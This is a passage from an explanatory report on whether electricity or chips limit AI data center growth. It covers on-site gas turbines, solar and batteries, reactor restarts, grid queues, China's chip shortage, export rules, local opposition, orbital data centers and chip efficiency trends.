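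In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. xAI had no air pollution permit for them. The company and the county health department said temporary turbines didn't need one in their first year. The law center and the NAACP argued that federal law required a permit for such a large source of pollution. People in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood nearby that already had several polluting industries, complained about the smell and worried about asthma.

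The evidence on how much the turbines worsened air quality is mixed. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but they covered only two days and left out ozone. University of Tennessee researchers found in satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide concentrations near the site had risen by 79%, while the average had barely changed. That pattern would fit a source whose effect depends strongly on the wind.

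In July 2025, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that turbines like these need permits even when temporary. The dispute has since spread to Mississippi, where the company built more turbines for Colossus 2. ServerNews reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, could be fined $6.1 million over its construction there and faces new litigation over the turbines.

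xAI did get its power years before a large plant or a new transmission line could have supplied it. Part of that speed came from running turbines before it had a permit, which other companies may not be able to copy. A developer that applies for the permit first might lose several months, but would still be much faster than one that waits for a large turbine.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels and batteries have no comparable manufacturing backlog. Factories worldwide make hundreds of gigawatts of panels a year, and a solar farm can start producing electricity before it is finished. Jendrischik argues that batteries, solar and wind farms can meet data centers' demand fast enough, while gas turbines can't. He writes for a clean energy website and clearly favors these technologies, but he is right about construction times.

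The difficulty is that a data center needs power at night. A gigawatt used around the clock comes to 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. In a sunny place, 1 GW of panels produces about 6 GWh a day, so the site needs at least 4 GW of panels. It also needs about 14 GWh of batteries to run through the hours when the panels produce too little. At illustrative prices of $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the cost is

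4 GW × $1,200 per kW + 14 GWh × $200 per kWh = $7.6 billion

This is nearly three times the cost of a gas plant of the same size, but there is no fuel to pay for. The calculation also leaves out winter and cloudy weeks. Covering the worst week of the year with batteries would be extremely expensive, so a practical design keeps gas generators for that week.

In *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, Baranko and colleagues (2024) modeled off-grid data centers in the American Southwest. They estimated that electricity from a system that gets 90% of its energy from the sun would cost about $109 per MWh, compared with $86 from gas turbines alone, and that a company could build the system in about two years. An AI company that still has to buy its chips can afford this, since it could pay $240 to $470 per MWh. However, the system needs roughly 100 square kilometers of land per gigawatt and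 enough gas generators to carry the full load.

American developers planned to add about 43 GW of solar panels and 24 GW of batteries in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration. With enough storage, the panels could supply about 11 GW around the clock. If the batteries can discharge at full power for three hours on average, they hold about 72 GWh, enough to support 5 GW of round-the-clock supply. Batteries would limit supply more than panels would if all of this equipment went to off-grid data centers. Most of it will go to the grid, where other power plants can supply electricity at night.

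### Old and new reactors

Owners can restart a closed reactor much faster than they can build a new one. Constellation closed the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 2019 because it couldn't compete with cheap natural gas. In September 2024 the company announced that it would restart the reactor, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, after Microsoft agreed to buy its output for 20 years. Constellation expected to spend $1.6 billion on the 835 MW plant, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. It first aimed to restart the reactor in 2028 and later moved the date up to 2027.

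Restarting Crane is cheap for a plant that runs nearly all the time, because the reactor and its building already exist. Constellation has to inspect and repair the equipment, replace the main transformer, train operators and satisfy the federal nuclear regulator. But only two other closed American reactors are serious candidates for restarting, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. The three reactors have a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, enough for fewer than a million B300s.

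Plant Vogtle in Georgia shows how long a new reactor can take to build. Southern Company applied for a license for two new reactors there in 2008, received it in 2012 and poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings in 2013. It expected to finish in 2016 and 2017 at a total cost of about $14 billion. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, and the cost reached about $35 billion including financing. Their combined capacity is 2.2 GW, so they cost about $16,000 per kilowatt.

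Most of the delay happened during construction. These were the first American reactors of their design, and builders started before engineers had finished the detailed drawings. Factories delivered large prefabricated sections that didn't meet specifications, so workers had to redo them. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017.

The next reactors of the same design should be faster and cheaper to build, because the drawings now exist and some of the workers have built one before. But a reactor ordered in late 2026 would start around 2034 even if it took only half as long as Vogtle. Smaller reactors won't add much electricity before then either. Under Google's 2024 agreement with the reactor developer Kairos Power, the first unit is planned for 2030, with 500 MW by 2035.

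### Transmission lines and connection queues

SunZia, a transmission line that can carry 3 GW about 550 miles from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona, took much longer to permit than to build. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and needed permission from federal agencies, two states and many landowners. The route also changed after the military objected that the line might interfere with a missile range. Construction began in 2023 and took about three years. Higher electricity prices could have sped up construction a little, but they would have done almost nothing to speed up permitting.

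A new power plant also has to wait for a grid connection. The grid operator simulates what would happen if the plant ran at full output and a major line or another plant failed. If a line would overload, the operator works out which upgrades are necessary and asks the developer to pay for them. Many developers withdraw when they learn the cost. The operator may then have to repeat the studies for projects later in the queue, because the withdrawals change which upgrades those projects need.

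Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that by the end of 2024, developers had built only 13% of the power plant capacity for which they requested grid connections between 2000 and 2019. They had withdrawn their requests for most of the rest. Since 2023, federal rules have required grid operators to study projects in groups and developers to pay larger deposits, which should remove some of the weaker projects from the connection queue.

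Data centers, as buyers of power, go through similar studies, usually with the local utility. A study may find that the site needs a new substation, and large transformers take two to three years to arrive. Wood Mackenzie reports that Siemens Energy was converting part of its gas turbine manufacturing to transformers because transformers were even scarcer than turbines. Siemens Energy plans to expand its production of transformers and high-voltage switches by about 50% by 2030, according to Utility Dive. On-site generation is attractive partly because it lets a data center open before this equipment arrives.

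### Enough energy but not enough capacity

A grid can generate plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to accept a new data center. Electricity is expensive to store, so power plants have to meet demand at every moment, including on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year.

A typical U.S. grid whose demand peaks at 100 GW has an average demand of 53 GW. If its plants can supply no more than that peak and a group of data centers adds a constant 10 GW, average demand rises to 63 GW, and the plants can still easily meet demand for most of the year. But peak demand rises to 110 GW, and the grid would have to cut off some customers. The utility therefore has to either build 10 GW of new plants that it needs for perhaps a few dozen hours a year or persuade the data centers to use less during those hours.

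Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much the second option could achieve in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), the source of the figure of more than 100 GW mentioned earlier. They collected nine years of hourly demand data from 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of American peak demand. Each area's ceiling was the highest demand it had already served in summer and in winter. They then added a constant new demand and calculated how much of it the users would have to cut whenever the total exceeded the ceiling. They raised this demand step by step until the cuts reached a given share of its yearly energy use.

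| Share of yearly energy cut | New demand the grids could take | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Even the lowest of these estimates is more than twice the 30 GW that all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need at full load. Most cuts would be partial. A 0.25% cut removes as much electricity as about 22 hours a year at zero power, but it is spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the new demand. In 88% of the affected hours, at least half of the new demand could still be supplied.

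Connecting a data center sooner is probably worth more than the computing lost to occasional power cuts, although owners object that their chips are too expensive to leave idle. At revenue of $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, losing 1% of the computing would reduce revenue by $100–120 million a year, while connecting one year earlier would add $10–12 billion. Restarting jobs and compensating customers would raise the cost of the cuts, but probably not nearly enough to change the result. A site could also cover an average cut with batteries. Supplying a quarter of a gigawatt for two and a half hours takes about 0.6 GWh, or $125 million of batteries at the price assumed above. Longer cuts would need more batteries or the backup generators that most data centers already have, though air pollution rules limit how often diesel generators can run.

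The technical objections are more serious. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission lines, so a region with 10 GW to spare might have none available at a particular site. Power plants also close for maintenance in spring and autumn, so the grid can't supply as much then as it does at its peak. The averages also don't show rare events. A cold spell lasting several days could require long cuts just when many gas plants fail, as happened in Texas in February 2021.

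Growing demand from electric cars, heating and factories will also use some of the spare capacity. The estimates are therefore best read as an upper limit on what flexibility can provide, and as a one-time gain. If data centers in the United States added 30 GW a year, they would use up 76 GW in two and a half years, which would still cover much of the wait for large turbines.

A trial in Phoenix, Arizona, suggests that data centers can make at least the average cut that the Duke figures imply, which is about 25%. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI, working with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility, reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by that much for three hours during a period of high electricity demand. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and left urgent ones alone. But the cluster was thousands of times smaller than a gigawatt campus, and the trial didn't test the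 rarer cuts of more than half of a site's power.

In August 2025, Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its AI computing when electricity demand is high. A Texas law passed in June 2025 requires new users of 75 MW or more to cut their demand or switch to backup power in a grid emergency. The law protects other customers, but it doesn't by itself get a flexible data center connected sooner.

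In the summer of 2025, PJM proposed connecting some large new users before it had enough power plants for them, on the condition that they accept power cuts at peak hours. Data center companies objected to making this mandatory, and PJM withdrew that part. Its board returned to the idea in January 2026 with a plan that lets large new users either bring their own generation or accept cuts before the grid reaches an emergency. A data center that accepts the cuts no longer has to wait for a new power plant, although it may still have to wait for a transformer.

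## Is electricity scarce everywhere or only in some places?

Electricity for AI is scarce in the regions where companies most want to build, especially in the United States. World electricity supply grows each year by much more than data centers need, and in China AI companies run out of good chips long before they run out of power. Companies can move some of their computing to places with spare electricity, but export rules and local opposition rule out many of those places.

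### AI's share of the world's electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that all data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030. One of the main scenarios in the agency's November outlook puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

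Based on the November figure, data centers' electricity use would grow by about 100 TWh a year. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects global electricity use to grow by roughly 1,100 TWh a year, so data centers would account for less than a tenth of the growth. In average power, global demand would rise by about 126 GW a year, including about 12 GW from data centers.

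These forecasts assume much slower growth than recent chip sales suggest. Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, and that figure has been roughly doubling each year. If it kept doubling, AI would add 120 GW during 2028 alone, nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's electricity users to add. Real demand would be lower because chips don't run at full load all day, but at that pace the world's surplus would still last only a few more years.

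### Where the strain is

Data centers are a small load on the world's grids overall but a very large one on a few of them. In the table, the British figures come from IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* and the others from the IEA.

| Place | Data center demand | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World | 485 TWh in 2025 | Slightly over 1.5% of electricity use |
| States and cities with large clusters | Varies | As much as 20–30% of electricity use |
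| Alberta, Canada | Requests for 16 GW | More than the province's peak demand |
| United Kingdom | Proposals for 50 GW | 5 GW more than the country's peak demand |
| Texas | Requests for 160 GW | Twice the capacity of all the world's large commercial data centers |

Companies request and propose far more capacity than they will build. At AEP Ohio, only about a third of the requested capacity came from developers who controlled any land. About a third of the capacity requested in Texas would be about 50 GW, still more than half of the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW in 2023. Alberta's grid operator responded to the requests it received by temporarily capping new data center connections at 1.2 GW.

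The problem is how much power each site needs. Fewer than 100 large AI sites will together need 50 GW, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA's November outlook. That is less than half a year's growth in world electricity use, but it averages over 500 MW per site, and each site needs its own power lines and substations.

Companies nevertheless keep building in the same areas. The IEA defines a cluster as at least 500 MW of data centers within a radius of 100 kilometers. About 60% of the world's data center capacity is now in clusters, and the share would rise above 70% if developers finished every announced project. More than half of the planned capacity is in existing clusters.

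### Which work can move

A company can train an AI model almost anywhere. It sends the training data to the site once, the chips process it for weeks or months, and the result is a set of files. Jobs that can wait until the next morning, such as classifying millions of documents, are equally easy to move.

For most everyday uses, AI models can also run far from the user. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so running a chatbot 5,000 kilometers away delays its answer by at least 50 milliseconds. The user would hardly notice, since writing the answer takes several seconds. An AI agent that works on a task for an hour could run on another continent. Spoken conversation is more sensitive to delay, and a robot that relies on a model in a data center to avoid obstacles needs that data center to be nearby.

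Law is a stronger reason to keep computing in a particular country. Banks, hospitals and governments often have to keep their data in their own country, and some countries use such rules to attract data centers. According to the IEA, 60% of the world's people live in countries that together have only 9% of data center capacity. Security is another reason, because the files that make up a leading AI model are worth billions of dollars, and their owner will want to keep them where it trusts the government and the courts.

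A large site also needs fiber links, thousands of construction workers and a permanent technical staff. These needs may explain the IEA's finding that 19 of 21 very large AI data centers in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. That threshold is low enough to include Abilene, Texas, which was not widely seen as a center of the computer industry before OpenAI's campus was built there. An AI company apparently needs a town nearby, though it doesn't have to be a big one.

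Bitcoin miners have moved much further for cheap power, but their machines need little beyond electricity and a slow internet connection.

### Training one model at several sites

A company that can't get 1,000 MW in one place may be able to get 500 MW in each of two places and train a single model across both. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Georgia and Wisconsin to do the same.

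In the usual method, each site holds a complete copy of the model and works through different training examples. After each step, a site has a list of proposed changes, one for every parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). The sites exchange their lists, average them and apply the same changes, so the copies stay identical. Each site then has to send

data per step = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

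An illustrative model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each would have 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, to exchange at each step. A pair of long-distance fibers can carry roughly 20 terabits a second, so the exchange takes about 0.8 seconds. If computing takes two seconds per step and the chips wait during the exchange, they are idle 29% of the time. The company can avoid most of that idle time by sending the first results while the chips are still calculating the rest, or by using more fibers. Distance adds little delay, since a signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers and back.

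Some of the work can't be split between sites. Within each site, groups of chips calculate individual layers of the model together, exchanging partial results thousands of times per step. If 5,000 of those exchanges each took 10 milliseconds, a two-second step would take nearly a minute. Each site therefore needs enough chips to run a complete copy of the model, but a site of a few hundred megawatts has far more than enough.

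Sites can also exchange results less often. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others. With eight groups, the resulting model was as good as one trained with constant exchanges, and the groups communicated 500 times less. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters, so it's less certain that the method works as well for models thousands of times larger.

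China has built a research network that connects 40 cities for distributed computing. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats the claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which computing jobs were run, because jobs that exchange little data would run efficiently on almost any network.

Splitting a training run across data centers eases a local shortage of power, but it doesn't reduce the total power or number of chips the run needs. It helps most where two medium-sized grid connections are quicker to get than one big one.

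### China has the power but not the chips

China is adding much more electricity than the United States. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that electricity use will rise by 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States in 2026. China uses more than 10,000 TWh a year, so its increase would be at least 550 TWh, equivalent to a steady draw of about 63 GW. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that the United States will add a little over 420 TWh in five years.

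Most of China's new power goes to factories, homes and cars, but plenty is left for data centers. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026) describes plans for nearly 90 data centers in Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city with surplus wind and solar power. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says China's power construction could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States.

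China's electricity supply has not so far made up for its lack of chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 GW of data centers of all kinds in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. They note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is a reason to look at individual sites.

The best-studied site is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates the campus's computing capacity, mainly from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of the cooling units on each building and excluded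 one zone that had too little cooling for AI chips. The four remaining buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. In one image, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower, and in another, colored ghosts around the fans showed that they were turning. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the equipment in those three at 170 MW, after allowing for the roughly one-quarter of racks in the area that are reportedly empty.

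The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types and numbers from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start running four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

The estimate for Horinger could be well off, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2. A more serious concern is that the researchers may have missed a much larger site belonging to Huawei or someone else, though they searched the main Chinese data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

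Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the power of Colossus 2's computing equipment, so readers can calculate how much of the gap comes from inefficient chips.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | About 1.15 million | 14 |
| Power of computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
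| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 480 | 1,200 | 2.5 |

Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger does. Its equipment also draws 5.6 times as much power, which explains more of the gap in total computing. Matching Colossus 2 at Horinger with Ascend 910C chips would take about 2.4 GW and 1.5 million chips. China's electricity use grows by 2.4 GW about every two weeks, though bringing that much to one site would still require new lines and substations. The chips would be much harder to get, since Huawei had sold only about 907,000 910Cs to all its customers by the end of March 2026.

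To match Nvidia's GB200 rack, Huawei needs 2.3 times the power and three times as many chips, although people often describe China's approach as trading power for silicon. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 chips to the Nvidia rack's 72 and uses four times the power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that it does 2.3 times less computing per watt. The whole system is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's, and each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as an Nvidia chip.

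Electricity is about 7% of a typical American data center's costs, so using 2.3 times as much would raise the total by only about 9%. Plentiful electricity lets Chinese companies use chips from older manufacturing processes, but they then need more of those chips.

Even the older chips depend partly on foreign suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* found that TSMC made most of the 910C's processor wafers and that the memory came from South Korea. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is currently the main obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

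The best test of whether chips are the binding limit in China is what would happen if it could get more. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. The article argues for keeping the export controls, so it may overstate how much the chips would add. Three million H200s would need about 5 GW, including cooling, which is roughly how much China's electricity use grows in a month.

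### Export rules and the Gulf

Chinese companies get around the chip shortage by renting chips in other countries. ServerNews reports an October 2026 forecast that they would have remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. These companies went abroad even though they could easily get power at home, which is strong evidence that they lack chips.

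The US government has since restricted this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies have needed a license since November 19 for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese customers. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses its foreign chips completely. More electricity in China would not shorten that wait, because Moonshot would be short of chips.

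The Gulf states have cheap gas, strong sunshine and money to invest, but they need US permission to buy chips. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and its American partners announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a main customer. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 3,500 watts per chip, G42's share would use about 0.12 GW, or 2.5% of the planned campus. Further licenses could allow enough chips to fill the rest, but the pace depends on the US government as well as the builders.

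The IEA counts almost 10 GW of planned data centers in the Middle East, most of them at a very early stage. The largest projects alone come to about ten times the region's existing capacity. The war that began in February 2026 has made these plans riskier, because data centers in conflict zones have become targets. An investor choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi now has to weigh Abu Dhabi's faster power supply against the risk of losing a building that holds billions of dollars' worth of chips.

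Export rules can also make the American power shortage worse by leaving more chips for American data centers. Nvidia's chips are scarce enough that other customers will buy those it can't sell to China or the Gulf, and about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States.

### Places that vote no

Residents can reject a data center even when it has power, land and chips on order. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 American states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

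We can't infer from these votes what a typical American town would decide, because a measure gets on the ballot mainly where people are already angry about a project. Forty towns are also a tiny part of the country. But a developer can't always move to the next town, which may not have a large power line or a gas pipeline nearby. If it does move, it has to start permits and grid studies again.

Before these votes, local opposition had already blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by the IEA. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so the lost capacity is smaller than that sum suggests.

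Generating power on site doesn't necessarily reduce local opposition, since gas turbines are also noisy and polluting. Lowering residents' electricity bills might reduce it. A developer that pays for its own grid upgrades removes one of the main complaints, and can afford to do so at current computing prices.

Companies can build data centers faster in China because residents have much less power to stop a project. China Money Network lists the absence of public opposition among China's advantages, but that absence doesn't mean residents agree to the projects. Cottier and Bye's satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for data centers at Horinger.

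### Data centers in orbit

Several companies want to avoid grids and neighbors by putting AI chips on satellites. A satellite that orbits along the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, so it needs hardly any batteries. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, 2025) estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground.

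Google's Suncatcher project would link groups of satellites by laser. One proposed group has 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of its center. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. The startup Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025 and ran small language models on it. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

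Launching the hardware is the largest extra cost. SpaceX's current communications satellites weigh about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power. At that ratio, satellites producing a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes and take 200 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes.

| Launch price per kilogram | Cost of launching 1 GW | Cost per year over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,500 (about the lowest list price in 2025) | $30 billion | $6 billion |
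| $200 (Google's projection for the mid-2030s) | $4 billion | $0.8 billion |

An AI company that still has to buy its chips could pay about $2–4 billion a year for a gigawatt of power. That would cover the launch at $200 per kilogram but not at $1,500, and the company would also have to pay for the satellites. SpaceX could start earlier than its competitors because it gets launches at cost.

Cooling is harder than the cold of space suggests. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator at 27°C that emits heat from both sides gives off

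2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 830 watts per square meter

where 0.9 is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter and 300 is its temperature in kelvins. A gigawatt needs about 1.2 square kilometers of radiator, and somewhat more once we count the heat that the radiator absorbs from the sun and the Earth. The solar panels would cover about 3.3 square kilometers at 22% efficiency. Radiators therefore add weight and cost but don't rule the idea out.

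Repairs may be a bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9% would have failed per year. At that rate, without the technicians who replace chips on the ground, only 62% of the chips in orbit would still work after five years. That is probably too pessimistic, because a restart fixes some faults. Radiation adds to the risk, although in a proton beam test, the memory of Google's accelerator began to show errors only at nearly three times the dose that Google expects over five years.

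Orbital data centers would use the same processors and memory as those on the ground. As long as chips are the tighter limit, sending them into orbit adds no computing capacity, and some would be lost to faults that a technician could have repaired on the ground. Orbital data centers make more sense for the 2030s, if launches become as cheap as Google projects and sites on the ground are still hard to connect to the grid.

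## How do gains in computation per watt shift the limit?

Gains in computation per watt make electricity less likely to be the limit only if they outpace gains in computation per wafer. With Nvidia's new Rubin generation, computation per wafer rises faster, so a wafer of Rubin chips will need about 64% more power than a wafer of B300s.

### The growth-rate model

Let W be the number of processor wafers in all installed accelerators, and a the operations per second that each wafer provides. Let P be the power available to data centers, and e the operations per second they get from each watt. The two-input model of chips and power then becomes

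running capacity = min(W × a, P × e)

Running all the chips takes W × a ÷ e watts, so power is the binding limit when

W × a ÷ e > P

Dividing computation per wafer (a) by computation per watt (e) gives the power that one wafer's chips draw. If a new design doubles both, capacity doubles and the same input remains the limit. If only e doubles, the same chips need half the power. If only a doubles, they need twice as much, so a country already short of power gains no capacity.

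Suppose, for illustration, that the number of wafers grows by 20% a year, computation per wafer by 40% and computation per watt by 30%. The power that the chips need then grows by 29% a year:

1.20 × 1.40 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.29

The table starts from chips that need 10 GW and a supply of exactly 10 GW.

| | Power supply grows 25% a year | Power supply grows 35% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power the chips need after five years | 36.0 GW | 36.0 GW |
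| Power available after five years | 30.5 GW | 44.8 GW |
| Binding limit | Power | Chips |
| Yearly growth in running capacity | 62.5% | 68% |
| Running capacity after five years | 11.3 times the start | 13.4 times the start |

With the slower growth in power, 15% of the chips have no electricity by the fifth year. Capacity still grows by 62.5% a year because each watt does 30% more computing than the year before. If computation per watt grew by 35% a year instead, the chips' power needs would grow by only 24% a year, and chips would be the limit even with the slower growth in power. Nobody can forecast these rates to within five percentage points, so the model is better for showing which factors matter than for predicting whether chips or electricity will be the limit.

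Actual growth is much faster than in the example. The computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves roughly 40% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 gives about 1.8, so each year's chips need about 80% more power than the previous year's.

The largest data centers provide a separate check on the 40% figure. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies that computation per watt rose by about 43% a year.

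### How fast efficiency is improving

The measured trend in efficiency depends on which chips are included. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American electricity research institute EPRI with Epoch AI, found that efficiency rose by 26% a year across 47 processors used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Across nine widely used AI chips since 2019, it rose by 40% a year, though with so few chips, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

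It depends even more on the precision of the numbers. The table compares Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022, with Rubin. Rubin's speeds are the totals in Nvidia's specification for a 40,000-chip data center, divided by the number of chips. Its power rating comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which reports an increase from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

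| Number format | H100 (700 W) | Rubin (2,300 W) | Gain in speed | Gain per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0× | 1.2× |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8× | 2.7× |
| 4-bit (training) | 1,979, using 8-bit numbers | 35,000 | 17.7× | 5.4× |

Over about four years, computation per watt rose by 5% a year with 16-bit numbers, 28% a year with 8-bit numbers and 52% a year for a user who switched from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis also found larger gains with smaller number formats between the previous generation and Rubin, with 4-bit and 8-bit speeds up about 3.5-fold and 16-bit speed up about 1.6-fold.

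Nvidia's specification fits those 40,000 chips into 100 MW, or 2,500 watts each. If each chip draws 2,300 watts, that leaves only 200 watts per chip for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. With Epoch AI's overhead multipliers, 100 MW would support only 17,000 to 22,000 chips at full load. Nvidia probably assumes that the chips run well below their rated power, in which case they would also run slower than the specification lists.

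Rated speed can also understate progress, because running a model depends heavily on how fast the chips fetch data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated speed therefore supported almost 80% more agent work than the year before.

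### Where the gains come from

Most of the improvement has come from lower-precision arithmetic and better chip design rather than smaller transistors. Nvidia published a breakdown of its progress in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), and the National Academies have an updated version that covers a roughly 5,000-fold gain in speed per chip over 12 years.

| Source of the gain | Factor over 12 years |
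| --- | --- |
| Lower-precision numbers (32-bit to 4-bit) | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 3× |
| Skipping zeros in the calculation | 2× |
| More silicon per chip | 2× |

Lower precision increases computation per watt because a circuit that multiplies two numbers digit by digit needs about a quarter as many parts when the numbers are half as long. Shorter numbers also take less energy to move.

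A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, so it saves energy when a single complex instruction does many operations, such as multiplying two small blocks of numbers. Tensor cores are circuits built for these multiplications. Excluding the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, GPU speed has risen by only about 20% a year, according to Epoch AI.

Designers also save energy by moving data less. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for reading one bit from ordinary memory and 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 500 operations, so a chip has to use each number many times after fetching it.

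In a 2023 breakdown, Nvidia attributed a 16× gain to lower precision and a 2.5× gain to smaller transistors. The next generation, Blackwell, gained 2× from 4-bit numbers and another 2× from extra silicon, but only 1.2× from smaller transistors.

Over the 12 years, speed per watt rose 1,250-fold. Removing the factors for lower precision and skipped zeros leaves a gain of about 20-fold, or 28% a year. That is close to EPRI's lower trend, though the calculation assumes that both techniques raised speed per watt as much as they raised speed.

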